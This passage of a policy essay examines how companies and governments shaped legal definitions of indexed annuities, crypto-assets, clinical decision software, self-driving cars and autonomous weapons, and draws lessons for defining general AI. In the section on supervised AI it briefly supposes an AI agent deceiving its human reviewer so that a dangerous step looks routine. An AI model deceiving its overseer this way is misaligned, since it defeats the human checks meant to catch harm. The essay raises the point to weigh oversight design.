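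By then they had also nearly won in Congress. Senator Tom Harkin, a Democrat from Iowa, where American Equity has its headquarters, had proposed an amendment to keep the SEC from regulating indexed annuities. ThinkAdvisor's *S. 3217* (2010) reported that Charles Grassley, Iowa's Republican senator, was among the co-sponsors. The amendment stalled in the Senate in May. In June, Harkin took it to the committee that was reconciling the House and Senate versions of the financial reform bill, and the Senate's negotiators approved it 8 to 4. InvestmentNews' *Senate conferees approve Harkin amendment on equity-indexed annuities* (2010) reported that most Republicans voted with him. The committee's chairmen, Senator Chris Dodd and Representative Barney Frank, opposed it, as did state securities regulators and the Consumer Federation of America.

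The amendment became section 989J of the Dodd-Frank Act. *H.R. 4173* (Bell, 2010) described its main condition while the committee was still considering it. An indexed annuity would count as insurance if the insurer's home state had adopted the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' model rules on suitable sales, or if the insurer agreed to follow those rules in all its sales of the product. An insurer could get the exemption through its own conduct even if its state had not adopted the rules. In return, customers would get some of the protection that registration would have given them.

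The best evidence of a company's influence on the wording is a 2008 letter in which American Equity asked the SEC to drop the rule or else exempt indexed annuities under adequate state regulation, and offered to help with the drafting. Section 989J follows a similar plan, and an American Equity vice president welcomed its passage. The resemblance does not prove that the company supplied the text, since state regulators had every reason to suggest the same thing. ProPublica's *Lobbying Relationship* links a former Senate Banking Committee staffer to H.R. 2733, a 2009 bill on the classification of indexed annuities, but the same entry lists an unrelated bill with that number, so the match may be accidental.

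Pechter (2026) argues in *How the 'Harkin Amendment' Enabled the 'Bermuda Triangle'* that the classification also helped attract private equity firms, which bought life insurers to sell indexed annuities and sent the investment risk offshore, though this is one commentator's opinion. Companies can also sell a similar product as a security. In 2024, the SEC adopted a registration form tailored to registered index-linked annuities (SEC, 2024).

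### Tokens that change status with the sale

A crypto-asset is a digital token recorded on a shared electronic ledger, or blockchain. Like the orange trees in Howey, a token is not a security by itself, and the Howey test is awkward to apply to it. Suppose a developer sells tokens to pay for a network it has not yet built. Buyers hope the developer's work will make the tokens valuable, much as Howey's customers relied on the company to grow their oranges. Three years later the network runs without the developer, and one of those buyers sells a token to a stranger on an exchange. The token has not changed, but the stranger may not be relying on anybody's efforts.

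American regulators have come to a similar view. According to *Krypto-Regulierung*, a report on a German investors' website, an SEC interpretation of 17 March 2026 treats Bitcoin, Ether, XRP and Solana as digital commodities, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) also relies on it. Any of them can still fall under securities law if somebody sells it through an investment contract. The classification determines which agency's rules exchanges and token issuers face.

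The CLARITY Act would have written a division between the two agencies into law and given the CFTC a large role. The House passed it in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134. On 15 September 2026 a motion to proceed failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 50, short of the 60 it needed. Senator Elizabeth Warren had said the bill was written "by the crypto industry for the crypto industry", as Asianet Newsable's *Cynthia Lummis Defends Stablecoins As Affordability Tool* reports, while Senator Cynthia Lummis defended it as bipartisan. Warren opposed the bill, and her accusation does not prove that a company drafted any particular clause.

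### Whether a reward is interest

One of the bill's longest delays came from a dispute between banks and crypto companies over stablecoins, tokens that issuers try to keep at a fixed price, usually one dollar. The crypto companies want to pay customers rewards on stablecoins. Banks compete for the same savings, so they gain if the law classes these rewards as interest and forbids them. Banks also have a reasonable argument that a product that works like a deposit should be subject to the rules for deposits.

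Legal 500's *Blockchain And Digital Assets News And Trends* (2026) describes the compromise that Senators Thom Tillis and Angela Alsobrooks reached on 1 May. Section 404 of the bill would have banned rewards that are economically or functionally equivalent to interest on a deposit, but would have allowed certain rewards for activity. Regulators would have written the detailed rules.

A customer with $10,000 in stablecoins might receive $400 a year for holding them, which looks like 4 per cent interest. Another might receive $400 for spending $20,000, which looks like a shopping reward. A company could offer 4 per cent a year on the balance to anyone who makes one purchase a month. A regulator would have to decide whether the purchase was a real condition or only a label, like the words "pipe tobacco" on a package of cigarette tobacco.

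The two senators' role in the compromise and the delay of several months before it are both documented. We can only infer that banks won the ban and crypto companies won the exception for activity, though each result suits the side credited with it. Even if crypto companies wrote much of the bill, as Warren alleged, they had to accept a clause that limited one of their products. The September vote does not show how much this dispute contributed to the bill's failure.

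After the vote, banks and exchanges turned to the SEC and the CFTC for answers, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026). In August the SEC had proposed exemptions that would let crypto issuers raise up to $5 million over four years, or up to $75 million in twelve months, without full registration. Rewards on stablecoins fall mainly under another law, the GENIUS Act, which takes effect on 18 January 2027. The main bank regulator issued its final rule under the act in October, but questions about yield and third-party arrangements are still open to interpretation.

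As of early December 2026, no statute divides crypto-assets between the SEC and the CFTC. The new Congress could start again in January, when Democrats take control and Warren is expected to chair the Senate Banking Committee. According to *Krypto-Regulierung*, an earlier report from the same website, Democrats are reportedly considering a bill that would give the SEC a larger role, and seven of the ten seats at the two agencies were vacant in November. New commissioners could interpret the Howey test differently, and no statute protects companies that rely on the current interpretation.

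### What carries over to general AI

A functional definition of general AI, like the Howey test, could apply regardless of the seller's label. If a company called its product an assistant, a regulator could still ask whether it worked for days without anyone directing it. Howey also bears on whether to judge components or whole systems. A developer might sell a model while a sister company sells the harness that makes it autonomous. The Supreme Court's majority would probably have judged the two together, as it did the land and the service contract. Frankfurter would have paid more attention to customers who bought only the model.

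A company's share of revenue from indexed annuities was a fair guide to its position on Rule 151A. Someone investigating an AI definition could likewise compare each company's proposal with its sales of autonomous products, and should expect the industry to split. Legislators could also follow Section 989J and exempt a type of AI product only if its seller met specified safety duties. If sellers could qualify by promising to meet those duties, somebody would need to check that they did.

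The stakes are much higher under a ban. Had Rule 151A survived, American Equity could have registered its annuities and kept selling them. Each of these disputes was also partly about which regulator would be in charge, because state insurance officials or the CFTC could supervise what the SEC did not. A company whose AI is banned can't register it or sell it under another regulator, so its competitors gain more from a definition that covers it.

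Delay would also have different consequences for general AI. Insurers sold indexed annuities for about fifteen years while their legal status was uncertain. Some customers may have bought unsuitable contracts, but the courts and Congress could still settle the question afterwards. People who fear general AI would not accept fifteen years of sales during a legal dispute. They would want an agency that could stop a product before the case ended. That would give companies a new reason to accuse competitors, since an accused company would lose sales while its product was blocked, even if it eventually won.

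## How firms fought over the definition of a medical device

American law counts a wide range of products as medical devices if their sellers intend them for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease. The definition covers machines, implants, the chemicals in laboratory tests and any "similar or related article". A wristband that counts steps is not a medical device, but it would be one if its maker sold it to detect heart disease.

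The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Many sellers must notify the FDA or get its approval before selling a device, which can require clinical trials, though some simple devices are exempt from review. Sellers must also give adequate directions for use, and they face recalls if a device proves dangerous. The FDA sometimes decides not to enforce these rules for a kind of product that meets the definition of a device. It calls this enforcement discretion, and it can reverse that decision.

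### IBM and the software exemption

After Watson, its system that answers questions in plain English, won the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*, IBM wanted to sell it to doctors. According to Bloomberg News' *This medical supercomputer isn't a pacemaker, IBM tells Congress* (2015), the company had been lobbying for two years to keep Watson largely free of FDA oversight. It argued that Watson was unlike a pacemaker and should not need long clinical trials.

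Unlike a pacemaker, which acts on the heart, Watson gives advice that a doctor can reject. Eric Topol, a genomics professor who had used Watson in his research, thought it needed less regulation than traditional devices because doctors make the final diagnosis. Arthur Caplan, a medical ethicist at New York University, wanted such programs to go through clinical trials like other devices.

Congress had already begun to consider new definitions. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, members of both parties proposed the SOFTWARE Act in October 2013, which would have exempted two new categories, "clinical software" and "health software". An IBM vice president and a manager from McKesson, a health company, were among the witnesses at a hearing in November. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Examining Federal Regulation of Mobile Medical Apps and Other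 Health Software* (2014) records that Joseph Pitts, who chaired the hearing, said that "software is not a medical device". Another Republican, John Shimkus, said that "what you call something matters".

Pitts also made a better argument, that a definition in a statute would give companies more certainty. The FDA had announced in September that it would regulate only some health apps, but a later official could reverse that decision. Frank Pallone, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that Congress changes laws slowly and might enact a definition that would not suit a fast-moving industry. He also worried about the consequences of permanently exempting some apps.

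McKesson supported the bill. In a letter of 24 October, McKesson (2013) thanked one of the sponsors and complained that the FDA regulated all health software under the broad category of medical devices. One of McKesson's own programs for advising clinicians had a class I recall, the most serious kind. *Representatives Grill Shuren, Advance SOFTWARE Act*, in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet, links to a report that the FDA might not have been able to take such action under the proposed law. McKesson may have sincerely thought the old definition outdated, but the recall shows the kind of protection the public could have lost.

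A new draft in January 2015 came closer to what IBM wanted. It would have made Watson "health software" and exempt from FDA oversight, according to Janet Marchibroda, a former IBM employee at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington policy group. IBM spent $26.4 million on lobbying between 2013 and June 2017, according to Fierce Healthcare's summary of an investigation by the health news site STAT. That figure covers all of IBM's lobbying, and the company said only a fraction went towards health software.

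President Obama signed the 21st Century Cures Act on 13 December 2016. Section 3060 removed some software from the definition of a device, including some programs that advise clinicians. Medtech Insight's *'Cures' Bill Circumvents FDA On Medical Software Regs* described software lobbyists as "delighted". IBM had hoped for more than this conditional exemption. Akin Gump's *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions* warned that many programs that support clinical decisions could still be devices. The government can also bring an exempt program back under the definition if it finds, after a comment period, that the program is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

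IBM's lobbying and its appearance before Congress are on record, but neither Bloomberg News nor Fierce Healthcare attributes any particular clause to the company or reports that it tried to have a competitor's product regulated. IBM wanted an exemption for its own product, and a rival could have used the same exemption.

### The four conditions

A program that advises clinicians is outside the device definition only if it meets all four of these conditions:

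- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, a test result or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

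The conditions left a lot to interpretation. In its 2019 draft guidance, the FDA planned to use enforcement discretion according to risk. It dropped that policy in the final guidance of September 2022, as the National Law Review reported. Any program that gave a single answer instead of a list of options was now a device, and so was one that calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease. A program that listed three treatments for heart disease could be exempt, but one that put a patient's risk of a heart attack at 12 per cent could not. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery advised its clients in *FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* (2022) that more programs would count as devices.

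The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance. Its lawyer, Bradley Merrill Thompson, accused the agency of an "end run around" the Cures Act, RAPS reported. According to MedTech Dive, the coalition wanted the FDA to accept that software could recommend a single treatment and still be exempt, and that software used for urgent decisions would not automatically count as a device.

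The coalition included both makers of regulated devices and software developers that had never had to deal with the FDA, according to FDAnews' *Coalition Challenges FDA's Clinical Decision Software Guidance*, so the sides did not divide neatly into regulated and unregulated firms. Fox, in *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance*, also lists patient advocacy organisations among the coalition's stakeholders. On the other side, Bayesian Health, whose software detects sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), told MedTech Dive that the clarity of the guidance was helpful. A company that already expects to go through FDA review benefits if its competitors must do the same, but it also benefits from knowing the rules, so the comment could reflect either motive.

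### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the chairman of the Senate health committee had been among the critics of the 2022 version. The coalition's petition may also have contributed, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

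The coalition got part of what it wanted. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program that gives a single answer still fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. Programs for urgent decisions are still devices, because clinicians don't have time to check the advice.

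Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compared the two versions for industry readers in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They could not see why the FDA had chosen enforcement discretion instead of reading the third condition more broadly. Either approach gives developers the same result, but the FDA can withdraw enforcement discretion at any time, which is the uncertainty Pitts complained about in 2013. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies on FDA rules, also wondered whether the agency had put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score that has not been properly validated can harm patients.

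On the same day, the FDA relaxed its policy on "general wellness" products. It had sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a wearable that estimates blood pressure, because, the agency said, measuring blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing disease. Now such a wearable can fall outside the device rules if, among other conditions, the company sells it only for wellness and makes no medical claims.

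The old policy seems to have hurt cautious companies most. Gonzalez and Newberger write that Apple, Garmin and Google had long sold watches with unregulated heart-rate monitors, while smaller companies that asked the FDA about similar products learned that theirs counted as medical devices. The two lawyers are drawing on their own experience, which may not be typical, but their account suggests that a vague definition can favour large companies even if they never lobby over it, because they can risk launching a product without asking first.

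### How the conditions sort one program

Suppose a company sells a program that helps doctors choose an antibiotic for non-urgent infections, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The table applies the 2026 guidance to seven versions of this program.

| Version | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists three suitable antibiotics in order of preference, with the evidence for each | Not a device | Meets all four conditions |
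| Names one antibiotic because no other is appropriate | Still a device in law, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | Fails the third condition only |
| Names one antibiotic although others would do | Device | Fails the third condition |
| Also reads data from a laboratory instrument to identify the infection | Device | Fails the first condition |
| Sounds an alarm when the patient may have sepsis | Device | Fails the third and fourth conditions |
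| Sends its advice to patients instead of doctors | Device | Fails the third condition |
| Lists three antibiotics but does not give the doctor the studies behind the list | Device | Fails the fourth condition |

The last version produces the same advice as the first. The FDA recommends that a company meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language what information the program uses, how the company developed and tested the program, and how well it worked in studies. The FDA also recommends that the program point out missing patient data.

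The FDA gives two examples that differ almost only in the information they show doctors. One program ranks cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies, and the other does the same with treatments for depression. The cancer program is exempt because it gives doctors the full studies and identifies those that best match the patient. The depression program is a device because it does neither. Its developer could make it exempt by adding this information, which helps doctors catch mistakes, so in this case the cheapest way to avoid the rules also makes the product safer.

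The first condition creates a worse incentive. A program that uses a patient's glucose results from a laboratory can be exempt, but one that reads a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes is a device. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. A developer who wants to stay exempt therefore has a reason to use fewer readings, even if more would improve the advice.

### Tests that laboratories make for themselves

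The other long dispute was over whether regulation should depend on who makes a product. A manufacturer can sell a blood test kit to any laboratory, or a laboratory can develop its own test and use it only in-house. Both can measure the same thing, but the FDA has traditionally regulated only the kits.

Laboratories were defending this arrangement by 1992, when the FDA had drafted a policy on unapproved tests. In its *Citizen Petition* (1992), the law firm Hyman, Phelps & McNamara asked the agency not to treat in-house tests as devices, arguing partly that FDA regulation would conflict with the separate federal law on laboratories.

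In December 2008, Genentech, a biotechnology company, asked the FDA to regulate every diagnostic test that helps to decide a patient's treatment. Welch (2009) explained that Genentech objected to laboratories making claims about the accuracy and effectiveness of their own tests without the scientific scrutiny that test kits received. According to the Gray Sheet's *FDA on lab test regulation* (2009), Genentech wanted the level of review to depend on risk. It also wanted the FDA to penalise companies that sold in-house tests without enough evidence for their claims about treatment.

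Genentech had a legitimate interest in accurate tests, since a wrong result can lead a doctor to give a drug to a patient it won't help. Kit makers had a more obvious commercial interest, because they paid for FDA review and competed with laboratories that didn't.

In a hypothetical case where review of a test costs $1 million, a manufacturer that sells 50,000 kits pays $20 per kit. A hospital that develops a similar test and uses it 500 times would pay $2,000 per use, and would probably stop offering it. But a large commercial laboratory that runs its own test 50,000 times would pay only $20 per use, so the exemption saves it a cost it could easily bear.

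In CLP, a laboratory trade magazine, a coalition of diagnostics companies and others opposed Genentech's petition. It argued that requiring FDA approval would delay tests that patients badly needed and keep others from ever becoming available. It also argued that the petition looked narrow but would cover the overwhelming majority of in-house tests, because laboratories develop them to help doctors choose treatments.

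The American Clinical Laboratory Association asked the FDA in June 2013 not to regulate in-house tests as devices, according to RAPS. It pointed out that federal law already sets standards to make sure laboratories perform consistently. Margaret Hamburg, then the FDA's commissioner, wanted companies to establish the accuracy and clinical validity of high-risk tests before selling them.

The association and Hamburg were talking about different safeguards. Good laboratory practice should ensure that a laboratory measures the same gene correctly every time, but its test could still be useless to a doctor if the gene did not predict whether a drug would work. Hamburg's requirement covers that problem, and Genentech's complaint was mostly about it too. The coalition's reply about delay does not address it, though losing a useful test also causes real harm.

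In a letter rejecting a petition from the Washington Legal Foundation, the FDA maintained that the definition of a device "clearly includes" tests for diagnosis and treatment. Laboratories had escaped the rules only because the agency had generally chosen not to enforce them. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to end that policy, but a federal court vacated the rule in March 2025.

The FDA had tolerated the exemption for so long that laboratories had built a business on it. AI companies could gain a similar advantage if a regulator promised to tolerate a type of product for a few years. They could also copy the way laboratories sell a result but keep the test, by selling an AI's answers over the internet and keeping the model. A ban that covered only the sale of general AI might miss a company that did this.

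### An exemption for AI with a person in the loop

Legislators who want to permit AI tools could copy the Cures Act and exempt systems that a person supervises. The office assistant in the earlier example, which asks its user to approve each step, would be an obvious candidate. But besides approval, the medical exemption requires that the reviewer be a health professional who can see the basis for the advice and, on the FDA's reading, has enough time to consider it.

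Checking the work of an AI agent that takes many small steps could take too much time. If a worker has to approve 400 steps a day and needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all would take more than 13 hours, so the worker would have to approve many of them unread.

People also trust automated advice too easily, even when they could check it. The FDA calls this automation bias. A doctor may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the software raised no alarm, and the danger is greater when a decision is urgent. This is one reason to doubt Topol's argument that regulation is less necessary because the doctor makes the final decision. The fourth condition depends on what the seller intends the software to enable, so a program can meet it even if some doctors never open the studies.

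The wording of such an exemption would also affect competition. A strict requirement to show the basis for advice could exclude a company whose system is more accurate but impossible to explain, while allowing one whose AI quotes its sources. In 2017, Fierce Healthcare described this "black box" problem as an obstacle for medical AI. The 2026 guidance relaxed the requirement by accepting a summary of the general approach, at a level of detail that suits the user. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to help companies with complex algorithms or trade secrets. Companies would probably fight over how much explanation an AI law should require, and those with the least explainable products would ask for the weakest standard.

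Still, the exemption may reflect a real difference in risk. Suppose a program gives bad advice in 4 cases out of 100. If it acted by itself, four patients would receive the wrong treatment. A doctor who has the evidence and enough time might catch three of those mistakes, which would justify exempting the supervised version. But if tired doctors caught only one of the four, the supervised version would be nearly as dangerous as the unsupervised one.

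Regulators could measure whether users can review a system's advice. The FDA already suggests that some developers may need to test whether users can review their software's advice as intended. An AI regulator could go further by planting mistakes in a system's proposals and counting how many its ordinary users notice. Companies would find it harder to influence that number than the wording of a label, though they might try to choose which users are tested.

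Medicine is also an easier case than general AI in one respect, because a doctor can compare a recommended antibiotic with guidelines that other people wrote. Someone who supervises an AI agent may have only the agent's own account of what it is doing, and a system able to deceive its user could make a dangerous step look routine. An exemption for supervised AI would be much safer if it applied only where the user can check the system's proposals against information the system did not produce.

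## How carmakers and governments defined autonomy

Legislators wrote traffic law for human drivers, so a state that wants to allow self-driving cars has to decide who is driving them. Governments that want to limit autonomous weapons have to decide which weapons count as autonomous. General Motors (GM) tried to use a definition to limit who could enter the market for self-driving taxis. Tesla and some governments benefited from definitions that did not cover technology they already had.

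### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts cars into six levels of automation:

- Level 0: the person drives, although the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- Level 1: the car controls either its steering or its speed.
- Level 2: the car controls both, but the driver has to watch the road all the time.
- Level 3: the car drives itself in certain conditions, and a person must take over when it signals.
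- Level 4: the car drives itself within limits, such as one city, and needs nobody to take over.
- Level 5: the car drives itself wherever a person could.

The levels describe how the person and the car divide the work, and they are a poor guide to how well the car drives. A Level 4 shuttle that circles a campus at walking pace may be less capable than a Level 2 car on a motorway.

The largest legal difference is between Level 2 and Level 3, because at Level 3 the person no longer has to watch the road. Michigan's 2016 laws treat an automated driving system as the driver while it is engaged, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Automated Vehicles; Driving & Testing* (2017). A passenger in a self-driving taxi may therefore send text messages, and in one kind of fleet the company must accept liability for crashes its system causes. Under the statute in Justia's *2017 Michigan Compiled Laws*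 (2017), lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control don't make a car automated unless it can drive without any human control or monitoring. A company that sells a Level 2 system therefore leaves the legal duties of driving with its customer.

### Michigan's self-driving taxis

In May 2016 Senator Mike Kowall and ten colleagues from both parties introduced a bill on "SAVE projects", in which a company would offer the public rides in a fleet of self-driving cars. The company had to own or control the cars and certify its own compliance with the conditions. Anyone who was not a motor vehicle manufacturer "may not participate", according to the text in LegiScan's *MI SB0996* (2016). Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, explained in Stanford CIS's *Michigan moves forward with autonomous vehicle testing* that GM could run such a network but Google and Uber could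 not.

John Krafcik, who ran Google's self-driving car project, asked a committee of the Michigan House to amend the bills so that Google could compete, according to Auto Service World's *Google Seeks Amendment To Michigan Driverless Car Bills*. The committee's version had a second route for companies that were not traditional carmakers. The Michigan Legislature's *Autonomous and Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016) lists Google as a supporter of the package on 20 September. When the governor signed the bills in December, Uber still opposed the "anti-tech protectionist elements" of the SAVE bill but acknowledged that a companion bill resolved many of them, according to Fortune (2016).

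Lyft, Uber's main competitor, supported the bills from the start. It sent written support to the Senate hearing, according to the Detroit Regional Chamber's *SAVE Act Paves Way for Autonomous Vehicle Testing in Michigan*. GM had invested in Lyft, which may explain Lyft's support, though Lyft may simply have wanted self-driving taxis to be legal.

Under the law as enacted, a company that is not a traditional carmaker can count as a motor vehicle manufacturer if it meets three conditions:

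- It has made automated cars in the United States that comply with federal safety standards.
- It has driven at least 1 million miles on American public roads with the automated system engaged and a test driver on board.
- It has at least $10 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee.

Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, had driven more than 2.5 million miles, according to Fox Business' *GM, Tech Industry at Loggerheads Over Self-Driving Cars*. That easily met the mileage condition. A start-up with 20 test cars, each driving 100 miles a day for 250 days a year, would have needed two years to meet it. The amendment helped the company that had complained but still kept out smaller ones.

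Harry Lightsey, a GM lobbyist, defended the restriction on safety grounds. He told the Associated Press that public acceptance would be critical and that an unsafe car could have "very harmful repercussions". This is a plausible worry, since one company's crash could turn the public against every self-driving car. But a traditional carmaker needed no test miles, and the state did not have to approve its certification. Lange, Licht and colleagues, antitrust lawyers who opposed the legislation, noted in *The SAVe Act* (2017) that some carmakers had not reported any road tests. In California's records for 2016, technology companies had driven far more automated miles than carmakers, and their test drivers had taken over less often. The comparison is rough because some companies may have tested on easier roads, but it does not support the idea that making cars qualifies a company to build self-driving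 ones.

Lange and colleagues also objected to a requirement for automatic crash notification, which they thought seemed tailored to systems such as GM's OnStar.

The law may not have excluded GM's rivals completely. Miller Canfield's *Michigan's New Automated Vehicle Legislation*, a law firm's analysis, concluded that a company outside the definition could arguably still run a self-driving taxi service. However, towns could charge it fees and impose their own rules, while the law protected qualifying networks from both until the end of 2022. A company that served 30 towns might have faced 30 sets of rules, which would have raised its costs, as in Salop and Scheffman's theory.

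### Copies in other states

In *GM bill is self-driving and self-interested*, Lowy (2017) reported for the Associated Press that legislators had introduced similar bills in Georgia, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts and Tennessee, without Michigan's compromise. Lightsey denied that GM was behind them, but legislators in four states said GM's lobbyists had asked them to sponsor such bills. Illinois representative Mike Zalewski said GM had sought him out. He had also received $2,000 in campaign contributions from the company, but denied that the two were connected. Maryland senator William Ferguson hoped GM would expand a factory near Baltimore.

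The evidence of lobbying over a legal definition is much stronger here than for the SEC's annuity rule or the medical software exemption, because the people who introduced the wording named the company that asked for it.

The carmakers were divided over the bills. Ford and Volvo belonged to a coalition with Waymo, Uber and Lyft that opposed them. Lyft had accepted this kind of restriction in Michigan but now opposed it in other states. Audi and its parent, Volkswagen, feared that the bills would shut out cars that still needed a driver ready to take over. Some of the bills also required a company to have "distributed" vehicles. Lange and colleagues pointed out that if a court took this to mean distribution through dealers, the requirement would exclude even an experienced carmaker that sold directly to its customers.

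Many legislators recognised the purpose. Colorado representative Faith Winter refused to introduce a bill because she did not want to "pick winners and losers". In Arizona, Bob Worsley, who chaired the state Senate's transportation committee, said that GM argued for the measure at a meeting with the governor's staff and that everyone else opposed it.

By April 2017, only Michigan had enacted a version. Georgia later enacted a self-driving law. The coalition had called an earlier bill's wording on manufacturers "unacceptable", the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. In Tennessee, one sponsor told the Associated Press that he wanted a compromise and that the disputed wording was there to get people to join the discussion.

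### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla sells an option called "Full Self-Driving" (FSD). In 2021 it cost $10,000, and Tesla stated on its website that the current features "do not make the vehicle autonomous" (Fortune, 2021). In a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates self-driving tests in the state, Tesla listed things that the test version could not handle, including emergency vehicles, construction zones and unmapped roads (quoted in Axios, *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous*, 2021). Tesla also told the DMV that FSD would remain a Level 2 system even after every customer had it.

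The DMV agreed that the test version fell outside its rules for autonomous vehicles because a human driver still had to monitor it, according to TechYes, a news site. Tesla could therefore test the software on public roads with customers at the wheel instead of trained safety drivers. Tesla also reported few automated miles to the DMV, as Electrek noted, so its record was largely missing from the state's annual figures on how often test drivers take over. Tesla stayed outside the rules by keeping its product at Level 2 and did not need to persuade anyone to change the definition.

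Tesla's description was true, since drivers needed to watch the software. But a seller can keep a product at Level 2 as long as it tells customers to watch the road, however good the software becomes. If a car needed correcting once in 100,000 miles, its driver would probably stop paying attention long before the correction was needed. The DMV had considered a performance-based measure. A memo quoted by the International Business Times suggested that Tesla would need 1 or 2 million miles per driver interaction to move to a higher level. Under that kind of test, a software update could make Tesla's car legally autonomous, whatever the company called it.

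The DMV later told a state senator that it was "revisiting" its decision on FSD, but it took action over Tesla's advertising instead. It adopted a judge's conclusion that the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and violated state law, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*. Tesla had argued that the DMV implied its approval by not objecting earlier, InsideEVs reported. The DMV permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". Tesla complied, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*. The case concerned the names Tesla used and did not make FSD an autonomous vehicle under California's rules.

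Two courts ruled for Tesla in October 2026. In Seoul, 88 owners wanted refunds because their cars could not drive themselves. The court found that the Full Self-Driving (FSD) package had never promised fully driverless cars, according to Realtid's *Domstol*, a Swedish report that cites Reuters. In the United States, a federal appeals court stopped Californian owners from suing as a group because they had not proved that all of them saw the same allegedly false statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The lawsuit continues.

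European regulators have kept the driver responsible too. The Dutch vehicle authority approved "FSD Supervised" on 10 April 2026, and six other EU countries had followed by late September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving release in the EU gets delayed* (2026). France rejected the current system, and an EU-wide vote cannot happen before December. Tesla claims that cars using the system are 4.1 times less likely to crash than manually driven cars. Nobody has independently audited that figure, and it covers the software with a supervising driver, so it does not measure how safe the software would be alone.

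### Weapons that do not exist yet

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The United Kingdom, China and the United States brought very different definitions to the talks.

The British Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous weapon as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". In 2018 a House of Lords committee found this "clearly out of step" with other countries' definitions and asked the government to change it within eight months, according to *Lords AI committee* by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, told Army Technology that weapons meeting the British definition were unlikely to exist for a long time, if ever. Engineers, he explained, call a robot autonomous if it has sensors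 and only a computer program controls it.

In 2018, China proposed five essential features of an autonomous weapon, listed in *China's Position on Autonomous Weapons*. The weapon must be lethal, act without human control during the whole task, be impossible to stop once activated, kill regardless of circumstances or targets, and learn by itself from its surroundings. A weapon that lacked any one of these would fall outside the definition, so an army could exempt a weapon by fitting an off switch.

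The United States, Norway and France focused on the level of human involvement, according to Army Technology. The table applies the three approaches to three invented weapons that closely resemble guns and drones armed forces already use.

| Weapon | United Kingdom (until 2018) | China (2018) | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it on | Not autonomous: it does not understand intent | Not autonomous: the crew can switch it off | Autonomous |
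| Drone that searches an area and attacks any radar it finds, and that nobody can recall | Not autonomous: it does not understand intent | Not autonomous: it attacks only radars and does not learn | Autonomous |
| Drone that a pilot steers to its target | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |

In a 2022 paper published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2022), China wrote that it wanted weapons to be secure, reliable, manageable and consistent with humanitarian law. The paper separates "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have features like those on the 2018 list, from "acceptable" ones. China has also endorsed a binding agreement. The United States gave negotiators a paper on the technology's "humanitarian benefits". Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, lists the paper.

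The British government promised not to develop lethal autonomous weapons, but under its own definition the promise ruled out little. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) welcomed signs that the Ministry of Defence was becoming more flexible. By 2024 members of the Lords understood that the government used NATO's definition of "autonomous", which left words such as "goals" and "parameters" undefined, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). The ministry now requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that choose and attack targets. The UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* notes that how much control is enough depends on many things, including the weapon's complexity and its operators' training. This is a fair reason not to set a single numerical standard, but it also leaves the ministry to judge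 its own weapons.

A country's definition of autonomous weapons is easier to understand alongside the rules it would accept. China could support a ban because its definition excluded existing weapons. The United States had a definition that included existing weapons, but it opposed binding rules. Both positions let the countries keep the weapons they had, though this doesn't prove that either country chose its definition for that purpose.

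The treaty's members work by consensus, so one country can block a definition that covers its weapons. At a conference that ended on 21 November 2026, about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument that may or may not be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its proposal depends less on how autonomous a weapon is than on what the weapon might do, so adding an off switch would not be enough to exempt a weapon.

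### Limiting entry and raising the bar

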